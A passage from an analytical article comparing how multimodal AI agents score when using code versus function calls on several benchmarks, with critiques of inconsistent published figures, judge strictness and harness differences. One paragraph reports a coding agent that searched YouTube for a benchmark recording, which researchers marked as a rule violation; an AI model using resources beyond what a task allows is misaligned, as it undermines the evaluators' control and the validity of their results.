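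The published counts don't separate searches from image edits, or useful edits from repeated attempts. This matters most for Kimi K2.5, which made 9.43 calls per task with code but attempted the required image operation at no more than 21.7% of the visual steps on any level.

Wei and colleagues contrast GPT-5-mini, which made 12.13 calls per task and scored 33.5%, with Gemini 3 Pro, which they say reached 56.3% by striking a balance. But the GPT-5-mini result comes from code mode, while the Gemini 3 Pro result comes from function mode, where it made 4.66 calls per task. In code mode, Gemini 3 Pro made 9.28 calls per task and scored 49.5%. It was still more accurate than GPT-5-mini with fewer calls, but the difference in calls was much smaller.

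### Is programming the real burden?

Wei and colleagues suggest that the models scored lower with code because they also had to handle programming details such as imports and files. The stable search scores and the higher V_true with functions fit this explanation. These results show that the difference arises mainly in the image work, but they don't isolate which part of that work causes it.

In their error analysis, Wei and colleagues assigned each failed attempt to one of seven categories, but they published each category's share only as an average over code and function calls. They report that code often failed because of syntax errors and that function calls effectively eliminated such failures, but readers can't check this from the averages.

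The averages also fit poorly with the idea that broken programs caused most of the gap. Three of the seven categories are shown here:

| Model | Function-mode advantage (points) | Execution errors (% of failures) | No image tool used where needed (% of failures) | Image tool gave a wrong or unusable picture (% of failures) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 9.0 | 1.5 | 39.8 | 26.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 6.8 | 6.0 | 31.5 | 27.0 |
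| GPT-5.2 | 3.8 | 3.1 | 40.2 | 22.1 |
| DeepEyesV2 | 2.7 | 9.5 | 47.5 | 22.9 |
| Qwen3.5-plus | 2.6 | 14.3 | 26.2 | 29.6 |

Kimi has the widest gap between modes and the fewest execution errors, while Qwen3.5-plus has the narrowest gap and the most execution errors. If all of Kimi's execution errors happened in code mode, they would make up about 3% of its code failures. Kimi failed 65% of the tasks with code, so these errors could account for at most about 2 points of its 9-point gap. For the other four models, the same calculation gives a limit close to or above the whole gap, so execution errors could still be the main cause of their gaps.

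Kimi and GPT-5.2 more often failed because they didn't use an image tool when they needed one. The programming burden could still be an indirect cause, if a model avoids code because code is harder to write. Alternatively, the harness may discourage code. In code mode, the model runs searches with ordinary function calls but has to write its image programs as text between special tags. A model trained to act through function calls may therefore favour search because it uses the familiar format.

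In Li and colleagues' rotation test, OpenAI models wrote code more readily than they called the function, which makes a general reluctance to write code less likely. The test didn't include GPT-5.2, but it suggests that a model's preference for one mode can depend on the harness and the prompt.

An agent may also ignore its assigned interface. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) examined 21 software runs in which agents had access to a GitHub tool server. Only six runs used the server's tools exclusively, and six completed the task entirely through shell commands. Telling the agents which interface to use made little difference. Agentic-MME controls this better, since its function mode offers no way to write code. But its code mode doesn't require the agent to write any code, so GPT-5.2's score in that mode is weak evidence of how well it programs image operations.

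### Inconsistencies in the published numbers

Qwen3-VL-235B has two different function-mode scores. It gets 34.9% in the main results, but 42.85% with all tools in the tests of tool availability and extra guidance. Gemini 3 Flash's function-mode scores are the same in the main results and both tests, so Qwen's should match too. The paper doesn't explain why they differ.

The 8-point discrepancy is larger than Qwen3-VL-235B's reported gap between modes. If 42.85% is correct, function mode would lead by 14.4 points instead of 6.4. The model would also move ahead of GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2 in function mode, and the two modes would no longer rank the models in the same order.

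Some of the published Overthink values are also inconsistent with the stated formula. The human solutions average 2.15 calls per task. The values for Gemini 3 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.2 match the formula. Gemini 3 Pro's code result, for example, is (9.28 − 2.15) / (2.15 + 1) = 2.26, where 9.28 is its average number of calls. The values for three other models instead equal their average calls divided by 2.15.

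| Model | Code, published | Code, by the formula | Function, published | Function, by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 5.64 | 3.17 | 3.36 | 1.61 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 4.03 | 2.07 | 1.54 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3.5-plus | 3.59 | 1.77 | 2.44 | 0.98 |

The published Overthink values for code mode suggest that Qwen3.5-plus was more wasteful than Gemini 3 Pro (3.59 against 2.26), although it made fewer calls. Calculated from the formula, Qwen3.5-plus's Overthink is lower than Gemini 3 Pro's. Under either calculation, all three models have lower Overthink in function mode than in code mode.

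A few overall accuracies don't match the scores on the three levels either. Weighting the levels by their number of tasks gives Kimi K2.5 46.5% in function mode instead of the reported 44.0%, and Qwen3.5-plus 46.5% in code mode instead of 44.5%. Recalculating every score this way leaves function mode ahead for all 11 models and keeps their order the same in both modes. The gap between modes grows to 10.8 points for Kimi and shrinks to 0.7 for Qwen3.5-plus. The number of mixed pairs that change order rises from seven to nine, though one of the nine changes order by less than a tenth of a point.

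According to the paper's abstract, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy falls from 56.3% overall to 23.0% on Level 3. The 56.3% is its overall score in function mode, where it scored 33.3% on Level 3. Its Level 3 score with code was 23.0%. The drop in function mode is also 23.0 percentage points, so Wei and colleagues may have mistaken the drop for the score. Their project page gives the correct 33.3%.

### Newer models

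Newer models have since replaced many of those in the comparison. ARC Prize's *Results*, a leaderboard for abstract reasoning puzzles, lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 and several versions of Google's Gemini 4 among the releases of November 2026. The sizes of the gaps may therefore be out of date, especially if developers have trained their newer models to work with images through code. The comparison didn't include any of Anthropic's Claude models.

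No later Agentic-MME results seem to compare the two modes. *OpenVisTool* (2026), which introduces training data for visual tool use, comes closest. It uses Agentic-MME as an additional test and runs GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 both without tools and with a shared set of tools. But it runs Thyme and DeepEyesV2 in their original code environments, so a gap between these two and the other models could come partly from the interface.

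## Why did a second two-mode benchmark find no general winner?

All 11 models in the Agentic-MME comparison did better with function calls, but results were mixed on MM-ToolSandBox, a benchmark that Apple released a few months later. Ma and colleagues ran four models on it in both modes. Two did clearly better with code, one scored about the same, and one did better with function calls. Differences between the models probably explain only part of this disagreement, because the two benchmarks also have very different tasks and use different kinds of code.

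### A simulated phone and a simulated user

MM-ToolSandBox has 258 scenarios. Each is a conversation in which the user makes two to five requests and sends three to six images. The agent has 511 tools for 16 simulated application domains, including email, notes, shopping and payments. In one scenario, the agent reads numbers from photographs of products, works out how many of each to buy, and adjusts the shopping cart when the user changes the plan. GPT-5.4 plays the user from a script, in which the user sometimes gives a wrong detail and corrects it later.

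The harness stores every image in a shared database under a stable identifier. In both modes, tools and messages refer to an image by that identifier, just as they refer to a contact or a calendar event, so an image from the first request is still available in the fifth. In code mode, the harness also blocks ordinary file reading and writing, so misplaced files, which Agentic-MME has to redirect, are hardly a problem.

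The benchmark uses two measures, and the main one is the agent success rate. For this measure, Claude 4.5 Sonnet reads the whole conversation, the tool calls and the images, and judges whether the agent completed the task, followed every detail of the instructions, used tools validly, avoided side effects and got the facts right. A scenario counts as a success only if the agent meets all five criteria.

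The second measure, Entity F1, involves no judge. A program compares the changes in the simulated device's data with the expected ones:

```text
precision = share of the agent's changes that were expected
recall    = share of the expected changes that the agent made
Entity F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
```

Entity F1 gives partial credit, so an agent that creates the right calendar event with one wrong field still scores well. Of the scenarios in which GPT-5.4 or Claude 4.5 Opus reached an Entity F1 of at least 0.8, the judge marked about half as failures.

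To check the judge, three experts labelled 100 of the agents' attempts. The judge agreed with their majority verdict on 86, a kappa of 0.71 (kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement). Most of its errors were on the strict side. It failed 12 of the 44 attempts that the experts passed, but passed only 2 of the 56 that they failed. Success rates on the benchmark are therefore probably several points too low. The labelled attempts came from Claude, GPT and Qwen agents, and none came from Kimi. The single agreement figure also doesn't show whether the judge is equally strict in both modes.

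### The same functions in both modes

In code mode, the model writes one block of Python per action, and the harness runs it in a persistent interpreter with the tools already loaded as Python functions. Suppose the user sends photographs of three event posters and wants the events in a calendar. With made-up names, the script could be:

```python
events = [
    ("Jazz night", "2026-09-04 20:00"),
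    ("Book fair", "2026-09-05 10:00"),
    ("Film club", "2026-09-06 18:30"),
]
for title, start in events:
    create_event(title=title, start=start)
```

The model read the titles and times from the posters itself, since it receives attached images directly as input. The script only calls a ready-made function repeatedly.

In function mode, the model uses its provider's own function-calling system, such as OpenAI's or Anthropic's. It can also pass a whole script to `execute_code`, so in principle it can do everything it could in code mode, though the script is wrapped in an extra layer of formatting.

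### How large are the differences?

| Model | Code minus function (points) | Approximate number of scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | +7.7 | 20 |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | +6.6 | 17 |
| GPT-5.4 | +1.2 | 3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | about −3.5 | 9 |

Kimi scored 41.5% in code mode. Ma and colleagues give its function-mode score as 45.0% while discussing a separate set of 50 scenarios, so treating that score as a result on the full benchmark is an inference. A single run of 50 can't produce 45.0%, because 22 successes make 44% and 23 make 46%. But 116 successes out of 258 round to 45.0%, so the score almost certainly belongs to the full benchmark.

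Ma and colleagues also ran two models three times each in code mode. The standard deviation of the success rate was 1.21 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.70 for Kimi. If a single run typically varies by about 1 point, the difference between two runs varies by about 1.4. On that assumption, GPT-5.4's gap could be noise, but the gaps for Sonnet and Qwen are far too large to be explained that way.

Three runs per model are very few, though, and neither Sonnet nor Qwen had repeated runs, nor did any model in function mode. If the two models with repeated runs are equally noisy, the true standard deviation could plausibly be from 0.6 to 2.8 points. At 2.8, Sonnet's gap would still be nearly two standard deviations, but Kimi's would be less than one. On these scenarios, it is therefore fairly certain that Sonnet and Qwen do better with code, but only likely that Kimi does better with functions.

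The choice of mode affects how far apart the models appear. Kimi leads Sonnet in both modes, but by 7.8 points in code mode and about 19 in function mode. In the decomposition used earlier, this change in the lead corresponds to an interaction of 2.8 points.

### What the tie at 41.5% is worth

The main leaderboard uses only code mode because Ma and colleagues wanted to test every model in the same harness. Claude 4.5 Opus leads with 48.8%. Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.4, with thinking set to high, tie at 41.5%, but their scores differ whenever the measurement changes.

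| Measurement in code mode | Kimi K2.6 (%) | GPT-5.4, high thinking (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Main leaderboard | 41.5 | 41.5 |
| Without scenarios where the simulated user failed | 41.3 | 45.8 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash as judge | 50.4 | 46.4 |
| Qwen 3.5-397B as judge | 51.1 | 47.2 |

The second row is a rough comparison because it leaves out 33 scenarios for Kimi and 46 for GPT-5.4. However, the judges scored the same attempts, and both alternative judges put Kimi about 4 points ahead. Kimi's score rose 8.9 points when Gemini replaced Sonnet as judge, the largest gain among the ten agents. Sonnet may be unusually strict with Kimi's attempts, but the human check included none of them, so it can't show whether this is true.

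Switching to function mode would also give Kimi a lead of nearly 5 points, if GPT-5.4's 1.2-point gap between modes holds at high thinking. The thinking setting matters much more, since GPT-5.4 scored 29.1% without thinking and 36.1% at the medium level. The tie shows that the two models are close in this set-up, but it's poor evidence that they are equally good at visual tool use.

### Do different models explain the disagreement?

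Only partly. No model ran in both modes on both benchmarks, but three of Apple's four models have close relatives in Agentic-MME. Here a positive number means that function mode did better:

| Family | Agentic-MME | MM-ToolSandBox | Shift towards code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi (K2.5, K2.6) | +9.0 | about +3.5 | 5.5 |
| GPT (5.2, 5.4) | +3.8 | −1.2 | 5.0 |
| Qwen (3.5-plus, 3.5-397B) | +2.6 | −6.6 | 9.2 |

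On both benchmarks, Kimi benefits most from function calls and Qwen least, which suggests that some of the preference comes from the model and carries over between benchmarks. This is weak evidence, because three families would fall in the same order by chance one time in six. All three also shift towards code by 5 to 9 points. Differences between model versions could explain some of that shift, but since all three families share it, the benchmarks are the more natural explanation.

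*VTC-Bench* is a better test because it ran several of the same models as Agentic-MME. It has 680 questions about single images, and the agent either writes Python or calls ready-made functions.

| Function minus code (points) | Agentic-MME | VTC-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | +6.8 | −0.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +4.5 | +0.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | +3.8 | −3.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, thinking | +2.5 | +0.9 |
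| Qwen3-VL-8B, thinking | +0.3 | +3.1 |
| DeepEyesV2 | +2.7 | −6.6 |
| Thyme | +5.0 | −1.8 |

For these seven models, the average advantage of function calls falls from 3.7 points in Agentic-MME to −1.2 in *VTC-Bench*. Across all 19 models in *VTC-Bench*, function calls did better for 14, including all eight Qwen3-VL models, but their average lead was only 0.7 points. Since the same models gave a mixed result on fairly short image tasks, neither the choice of models nor Agentic-MME's use of short, visual tasks can fully explain the difference between the benchmarks.

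GPT-5.2 is the most informative case because it seldom wrote image code in Agentic-MME but scored higher with code in *VTC-Bench*, at 44.6% compared with 36.0% without tools. It could hardly have made that gain without writing code, so it can program useful image operations, and something in Agentic-MME's prompt, format or tasks kept it from doing so. *VTC-Bench* used a strongly worded prompt by default, and in its tests with three models, fuller prompts raised scores. It also had no web search, so the agent never had to switch between writing code for images and calling functions for search.

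### Code that composes tools and code that replaces them

The most obvious difference between Apple's MM-ToolSandBox and Agentic-MME is that code combines ready-made functions in the first and replaces them in the second. In text experiments where code calls the same functions that function mode offers, it has usually done as well as function calling or better. Patel and colleagues found this for 11 of 14 models, and Rai found it for all three models tested. MM-ToolSandBox is more like those experiments than like Agentic-MME in this respect, since most of its tools act on messages, notes and orders.

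Its image work also depends much less on the interface. Functions for cropping, rotating and enhancing are available in both modes, but the scoring doesn't require them. The agent usually has to read images it can already see, and it often misreads them. In about half of the code-mode failures of the four models that Ma and colleagues examined, the agent took the right steps with wrong information from an image. Claude 4.5 Opus, for example, got four characters wrong when it copied a 17-character part number from a dense screenshot into a note. The call that created the note succeeded, and writing it as JSON would not have corrected the number.

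An agent in Agentic-MME that fails to produce a good image crop loses the evidence it needs, so the difficulty of programming directly affects the step that decides the answer. This is consistent with the lower image scores that Wei and colleagues found with code. But *VTC-Bench* shows that replacing functions with free-form code doesn't always reduce accuracy. The loss is probably larger when the prompt, the sandbox or switching between formats adds to the work.

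### Long tasks and short ones

Agentic-MME's tasks are also much shorter. Its human solutions average 2.15 calls, while runs in MM-ToolSandBox average 28 to 55 steps, including the simulated user's. The agent in MM-ToolSandBox often has to find a record before changing or deleting it. A script can search, filter and update in one action, so code can save more steps on these longer tasks.

Length may also matter because it separates requests from the images they refer to. Agents did nearly 20 points worse when the user sent all the images at the start than when the user sent them along the way, apparently because later requests referred to images from dozens of exchanges earlier. Function mode could push those images further back, because it puts every result into the context unless the agent uses `execute_code`. Ma and colleagues didn't compare the modes under each arrangement, so the effect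 of function mode here is a guess.

It is also impossible to say how much of the shift comes from task length and how much from the kind of code, because Apple's tasks are longer than Agentic-MME's and their code also calls shared functions. *VTC-Bench* doesn't separate the two either. Its reference solutions average five operations, but in function mode the models' answers typically depended on only one or two, so in practice its tasks may have been about as short as Agentic-MME's.

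### A function mode that contains code

Apple's function mode includes an `execute_code` function, which should narrow the gap between the benchmark's two modes. Adding a code tool to ordinary functions improved accuracy on *E-Bench*, so `execute_code` probably strengthens Apple's function mode too. Agentic-MME's function mode has no such tool. This difference should favour functions on Apple's benchmark, so it can't explain why the results there shifted towards code.

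This makes the lower scores for Sonnet and Qwen more puzzling, because either model could have wrapped its code-mode scripts in `execute_code` and run them unchanged. No operation was missing, so the lower scores must come from how the models used the interface. Perhaps they used code only for calculations and made the other calls one at a time. *MintAct* (2026), which trains a visual agent partly in Apple's environment, describes the tool similarly, as a way to do intermediate computation, transform data and inspect images. Ma and colleagues don't report how often their agents used `execute_code`, so this explanation is untested.

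Kimi's better results with functions have at least two possible explanations. It may write structured calls more reliably than code, as a related model did in Agentic-MME, or code mode may have left out information it needed. The example search result in Apple's code-mode prompt gives a tool's name and parameters but doesn't describe what the tool returns. If real search results look the same, Kimi may have lacked the kind of hints that two of Rai's three models needed. Missing hints should matter less here, because Apple's agents have up to 100 steps and can print a result before using it. But they could still make a model appear worse at using code than it is.

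Two more runs would separate most of these causes. Letting Agentic-MME's code agents call its 13 image functions would show how much of the function-mode advantage comes from code agents having to write those operations themselves. Removing `execute_code` from Apple's function mode would show how much code contributes to Kimi's 45.0%, and whether Sonnet and Qwen were using the tool at all.

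## What remains unfair after the modes have been normalised?

Agentic-MME's harness gives both modes the same image numbers, file names and answer scoring, but at least eight differences remain. Here they are in order of their likely effect on accuracy in Agentic-MME. The order is a judgement, because no published experiment seems to have removed just one of them and rerun both modes.

| Remaining difference | Mode it favours | Likely effect on accuracy | Measured? |
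|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates | Function, for most models | A few points for some models | Yes, but not between modes |
| Training habits and sandbox conventions | Depends on the model | A few points | Indirectly |
| Adjustments for individual models | Probably code | Unknown, possibly large | No |
| Two protocols in code mode | Function | A few points for some models | No |
| Range of operations | Code | Small here, large in an open sandbox | Partly |
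| Prompts and tool lists that don't match | Either | Probably a point or less | No |
| Operations the tracer misses | Function | None, but changes V_tool | No |
| Counting of calls and pictures | Code | Little or none, but changes V_true and Overthink | No |

### Coordinates

The crop function takes positions on a scale from 0 to 1000, which many models learned to use, but a script needs pixels. If such a model uses that scale in a script, the crop of the shop sign becomes `img.crop((250, 400, 500, 600))`. On a picture of 1,952 by 1,747 pixels, this misses the sign completely, landing above and to the left of it. Every crop with this mistake comes from the top left 29% of the picture, and Python reports no error.

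*Think Before You Locate* (2026), a study of medical images, shows how much the choice of coordinate scale can matter. Its 9,630 test questions ask for a box around part of an image but don't specify a scale. The researchers scored the same answers twice, reading the coordinates first as pixels and then as positions from 0 to 1000. The score is the area that the predicted and correct boxes share, divided by the total area they cover, averaged over all questions.

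| Qwen3.5 model | Read as pixels (%) | Read as 0–1000 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 4B | 1.55 | 8.21 |
| 4B, thinking | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| 9B | 1.04 | 13.05 |
| 27B | 2.64 | 13.30 |

The 4B model with thinking beats the 27B model if the scorer treats the answers as pixels, but scores only about a third as high as the 27B model on the other scale. A harness that uses the wrong scale can therefore rank two models in the wrong order.

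The function's coordinate format also favours some models over others. *LookAnything* (2026) lists the coordinate conventions of several models. Qwen2.5-VL-7B uses pixels, DeepSeek-V4-Flash uses a scale of 0 to 999, and Gemini models give the vertical position before the horizontal one. A Gemini model therefore has to swap the order to use Agentic-MME's crop function. Gemini 3 Pro has the highest score in function mode, so it evidently does this correctly most of the time.

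Resizing adds another conversion. *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe* (Shi, Gan and Jiang, 2026) reports that the interfaces of GPT, Claude and Qwen models shrink images that exceed a token budget, while Gemini's fits every image to a fixed grid. An average Agentic-MME picture takes up about 3,350 tokens of 32 by 32 pixels. That fits GPT-6.1's budget of 8,192 but exceeds Qwen3-VL's budget of about 2,500, so Qwen3-VL would see the picture at about 87% of its original width and height. If it copied pixel positions from the smaller picture into a script, they would all be about 13% too small, an error that the crop function avoids.

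*GUI-Primitives* (2026), a test of finding controls in screenshots, describes a likely case of hidden image resizing with GPT-5. On a screenshot 3,840 pixels wide, the model clicked at (662, 541), while the correct box started at (1774, 1586). The researchers attribute the miss to a hidden reduction to 1,024 pixels. But scaling the click back up gives (2483, 2029), which is still outside the box, so the reduction can't be the whole explanation. Their fix is still sensible. They shrink each image to at most 1,500 pixels before sending it, then scale the answer back up by the known factor.

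Agents that zoom have to convert positions repeatedly, and some do it badly. Shi, Gan and Jiang asked agents to mark every copy of a symbol in architectural drawings. The Gemini 3.8 and Qwen3-VL agents counted the symbols about as accurately as the same models did on fixed tiles, but placed only 64% and 21% of their points correctly. With the tiles, where the researchers' software converted the positions back, the models placed 95% and 70% correctly.

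Gemini 3 Flash's results in Agentic-MME give a rough idea of the size of the disadvantage, because the model attempted image operations about as often in both modes. In Wei and colleagues' Level 1 results, its V_tool was 72.8% with code and 67.0% with functions, but its V_true was 28.1% with code and 35.2% with functions. Its overall accuracy with code was 47.7%, only a point above its score with search and no image tools, while functions added 5.5 points. Wrong coordinates would produce this pattern, but so would other mistakes in the scripts. Qwen3.5-plus lost only 1.6 points of V_true on Level 1, so the problem doesn't affect every model equally.

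*VTC-Bench* avoids much of this difference. Its prompt includes the image size, and its crop operation takes a position, width and height as whole numbers, apparently pixels, in both modes. Gemini 3 Flash scored almost the same in both modes. This is only weak support for the coordinate explanation, because the two benchmarks differ in many other ways. Researchers could test the explanation directly, with little work, by adding the image size and a small conversion function to Agentic-MME's code mode and running it again.

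### Training habits and clashing sandboxes

In Agentic-MME, Thyme scored 18.0% with code and 23.0% with functions, a difference of about 21 tasks. It should have been one of the models that benefited most from code, because Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Thyme*, trained it on about 500,000 examples of when and how to write image-processing code.

One possible reason is that Thyme learned to program in an unusually helpful sandbox.

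| | Thyme's own sandbox | Agentic-MME's code mode |
|---|---|---|
| Input picture | Ready-made variable `image_path` | Environment variable `ORIGINAL_IMAGE_PATH` |
| Libraries | Imports some, such as OpenCV, in advance | The prompt lists what is available |
| Results | Looks for variables with names like `processed_path` | Expects numbered files in a set folder |
| Crop boxes that run off the picture | Adjusts them to fit | No adjustment in the prompt |
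| Several scripts in a row | Keeps variables and imports | The prompt mentions only saved pictures |

Thyme's sandbox also repairs indentation. This script would work there:

```python
img = cv2.imread(image_path)
sign = img[699:1048, 488:976]
processed_path = "sign.png"
cv2.imwrite(processed_path, sign)
```

The script would stop at the first line in an ordinary Python sandbox because it neither imports `cv2` nor defines `image_path`. Wei and colleagues may have supplied both for Thyme, but they don't list their adjustments.

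The process scores only partly fit this explanation. Thyme's V_true on Level 1 hardly differed between modes, so missing files or crashed scripts can't have made much difference there. On Level 2, V_true was 4.2% with code and 13.3% with functions, and accuracy was 10.5% and 20.7%. The difference in accuracy is about 14 tasks, the largest part of the overall gap. Level 2 tasks often need several image steps, so a model that tries to reuse variables from an earlier script could fail at the second script. This is a guess that could be confirmed or ruled out by checking the error logs.

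Random sampling may also harm code more than function calls. During training, Zhang, Lu and colleagues noticed that one stray character in a variable name could stop a whole script, so they set the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to 1 for text and 0 for code. A harness that uses one moderate temperature for everything would be more likely to break a long script than a short function call.

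*VTC-Bench* offers a partial test of the sandbox explanation, because it used Thyme's own framework, mainly for specialised open models like these:

| Model, accuracy (%) | No tools | Code | Function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thyme | 27.4 | 28.8 | 27.1 |
| DeepEyesV2 | 24.9 | 30.0 | 23.4 |
| DeepEyes | 26.5 | 27.1 | 29.3 |
| V-Thinker | 22.1 | 23.8 | 24.4 |

Thyme and DeepEyesV2 did better with code here, the reverse of their Agentic-MME results. Thyme's lead with code is 12 of 680 questions and could be chance. DeepEyesV2's lead of 45 questions is more convincing, but familiarity with the sandbox may not explain it, because the framework was built for Thyme. The tasks also didn't require web search, which both models are very bad at. Testing each specialised model on the same tasks in both its own sandbox and the shared one would separate programming ability from familiarity with a particular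 sandbox.

### Adjustments for individual models

Wei and colleagues' adjustments and manual corrections could have made the comparison more or less fair. If Thyme received the variables it normally works with, the comparison probably became fairer. If people fixed only the failures they happened to notice, the models whose logs they read most closely gained an advantage that nobody can now measure.

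The adjustments probably raised scores more in code mode than in function mode, because function calls need little adjustment. Without them, the average gap between modes might have been wider. It's hard to say by how much, but the adapter scores that Liu and Han cite show that such adjustments can have a very large effect.

Some adjustments also do part of the task for the model. Giving the input image a familiar variable name removes an arbitrary obstacle, but adjusting a crop box that extends past the edge of the image corrects a geometric mistake by the model. This is unfair if another model gets an error message for the same mistake.

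Other image benchmarks have stricter rules for this. *RSLiveBench-UAV* (2026), which tests models on aerial images, publishes a fixed conversion for each model with an unusual coordinate scale. For example, it multiplies GeoChat's 0-to-100 coordinates by ten. It doesn't clip or reorder invalid boxes. *UHR-Micro* (2026), a benchmark of very large satellite and aerial images, uses a model's documented scale if there is one. Otherwise, it tries several scales on a separate set of questions and fixes the choice before the real test. Agentic-MME could likewise settle its sandbox adjustments on practice tasks and publish the list. It could also rerun a sample of the test without them.

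### Two protocols in code mode

Agentic-MME's code mode still uses function calls for search, so an agent in that mode has to switch formats when a task needs both scripts and searches, while an agent in function mode uses one format throughout. On the petrol station task, the agent in code mode would write a script between special tags to crop the sign, make three searches with function calls, and then write another script for the price board. Scripts can't call the search functions, so the agent would also have to copy anything it needs from the search results into the next script.

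Switching formats doesn't seem to harm search, but it may make models less likely to work on images. That would explain why GPT-5.2 made good use of code in *VTC-Bench*, which has no search functions, but rarely wrote image code in Agentic-MME. *VTC-Bench* also gives the model a tool description of its code interpreter, so GPT-5.2 may have been able to submit its programs through an ordinary function call.

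*AgentVista* provides `code_interpreter` as one of four tools with structured inputs and outputs, alongside web search, image search and page navigation. This removes the second protocol without changing what the agent can do. But it also requires the agent to write programs inside structured calls, where some older OpenAI models produced broken line breaks. Running Agentic-MME's code mode with both special tags and structured calls would show whether the tags were the problem for GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5.

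### Operations that no function provides

Agentic-MME's tile-counting task shows what code can do beyond the 13 image functions. The picture shows a bathroom wall covered in very small tiles. The tilers round the number of tiles to one significant figure and charge a penny per second of work. John takes 7 seconds per tile and Steve takes 14. The task is to work out what the whole wall cost.

The reference solution measures gradients (how sharply the brightness changes from one pixel to the next) and looks for regular peaks at the grout lines. It finds 19 peaks in one direction and 7 in the other, and estimates that a tile is 30.5 pixels wide and 56.5 pixels high, which gives 99 columns and 71 rows. None of the image functions can take these measurements.

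The task is less one-sided than it looks, because the tile count is rounded to the nearest thousand. The reference solution gives the product of 71 and 99 as 7,075 instead of 7,029, but both round to 7,000. Together, the two men lay three tiles every 14 seconds, so 7,000 tiles take 32,667 seconds and cost £326.67. Any count from 6,500 to 7,499 leads to the same answer. An agent in function mode could therefore get it right by enlarging part of the wall, counting the tiles in it and multiplying, as long as its estimate was within about 7% of the true count.

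Function mode also has no calculator. In the Level 2 clipboard task, the agent must calculate 11/21 × 3 × 8 and round the result to 12.57. A strong model can do this without help, but a long chain of such steps would give code mode an advantage.

What an agent can do by writing code depends mainly on what else is in the sandbox. *Sandboxed Coding Agents are Competitive Omni-modal Task Solvers* tested agents on questions about video and audio, with models that accept only text and images. One question combined a photograph of a university tour sign with an audio guide to a sports facility, and asked for the distance between the two places. The agent first tried a speech recognition library, which returned nothing intelligible. It then looked for the recording on YouTube, which the researchers marked as a rule violation. Finally, it installed the speech recogniser Whisper, identified the place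 from the transcript and calculated the correct distance of 169 km.

The same model, GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort, also ran in two agent systems with predefined tools. The last row shows the best score by any model that takes in video and audio directly.

| Accuracy (%) | OmniGAIA (questions needing several sources) | SocialOmni, Level 1 (social perception) | LVOmniBench (long videos) | VideoZeroBench (hard video questions) |
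|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in Codex, free code | 61.4 | 72.0 | 58.0 | 27.2 |
| GPT-5.4 in OmniAgent | 66.4 | 55.0 | 33.0 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.4 in Agent-Omni | 41.1 | 37.0 | 36.0 | 5.0 |
| Best audio-video model | 66.1 | 90.0 | 69.0 | 17.8 |

Free code beat both systems on three of the four benchmarks, often by a wide margin. OmniAgent did better on OmniGAIA, so a well-chosen set of tools can outperform free code. With the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 in Codex reached 75.0% on OmniGAIA, ahead of every other system tested, but it trailed the best audio-video model by 15 points on SocialOmni and 12 points on LVOmniBench.

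These results can't be attributed to code alone, because the agents could also search the web, install packages and download other models. Media extraction, transcription and web search were the tools most clearly associated with success, while Python scripts had mixed results. Much of what the agents could do therefore came from programs other people had written. Agentic-MME's code mode offers only five libraries, so its advantage over a fixed list of functions should be much smaller.

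Code also can't fully replace perception. When GPT-5.4 could no longer look at images directly, its score on LVOmniBench fell from 58% to 41%. Its OmniGAIA score rose slightly, from 61.4% to 64.4%, which suggests that many of that benchmark's questions depend more on text and speech than on pictures.

*VTC-Bench* tries to equalise the range of operations by telling code agents to implement only those that function mode offers, with the same parameters. This makes the modes easier to compare, but it forbids the custom operations that are a main reason to use code. The restriction also depends on the model following the prompt, unless the harness checks every script. A benchmark that allows free-form code could instead label the tasks that need an operation outside the function list and report their scores separately.

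### Prompts and tool lists that don't match

Some of Agentic-MME's instructions for function mode conflict with its published schemas. The prompt lists an `enhance` function, which adjusts brightness, contrast and sharpness, but the schemas don't include it. The prompt also has the agent choose a picture for reverse image search with `image_index`, while the schema accepts only `image_ref` or `image_path`. An agent that uses `image_index` might get an error, or the harness might ignore the index and search the wrong picture, because the schema doesn't require any arguments.

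The code-mode prompt uses the correct arguments for image search, so these mismatches favour code. They can't have mattered much, because search scores are nearly the same in both modes and `autocontrast` and `sharpen` can do part of what `enhance` does. The software Wei and colleagues ran may not have had these errors at all.

Other differences in the prompts favour function mode. Its prompt explains the coordinate system and gives an example of a crop, while the code prompt contains nothing about coordinates. Li and colleagues' rotation test showed that wording can have a large effect on behaviour, so even this short explanation could matter. Supplying it in both modes would take almost no effort.

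*VTC-Bench* has similar problems. The paper gives the number of tools as 32 in some places and 35 in others, while its table lists 33. The code prompt contains 35 operations because it splits colour conversion into three. More seriously, the default system prompt tells the agent to "invoke just one appropriate function" at a time, while the code instructions say that the listed functions don't exist. If code agents received both, the prompt discouraged them from combining several operations in one script, which is one of the main advantages of code. Generating the prompts and schemas for both modes from a single list of operations would prevent most of these errors.

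### Operations the tracer misses

Loops and helper functions can hide operations from the tracer. This script cuts a picture into nine parts:

```python
def part(a, row, col):
    h, w = a.shape[0] // 3, a.shape[1] // 3
    return a[row*h:(row+1)*h, col*w:(col+1)*w]

for i in range(9):
    cv2.imwrite(f"{folder}/transformed_image_{i+1}.png",
                part(arr, i // 3, i % 3))
```

A script can make nine crops by calling one function in a loop, but its syntax tree contains only one array selection, inside a function that could have any name. To count the crops correctly, the tracer has to determine that the loop calls this function nine times. The tracer can also overcount, because a script can contain a crop that never runs or whose result the agent never saves.

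Wei and colleagues don't report how accurate the tracer is. GPT-5.2's process scores suggest the tracer may have missed some operations, but Thyme's high V_tool shows that the tracer recognises many others. It may therefore favour models that write common patterns such as `img.crop` over those that write their own helper functions, which would distort comparisons between models as well as between modes.

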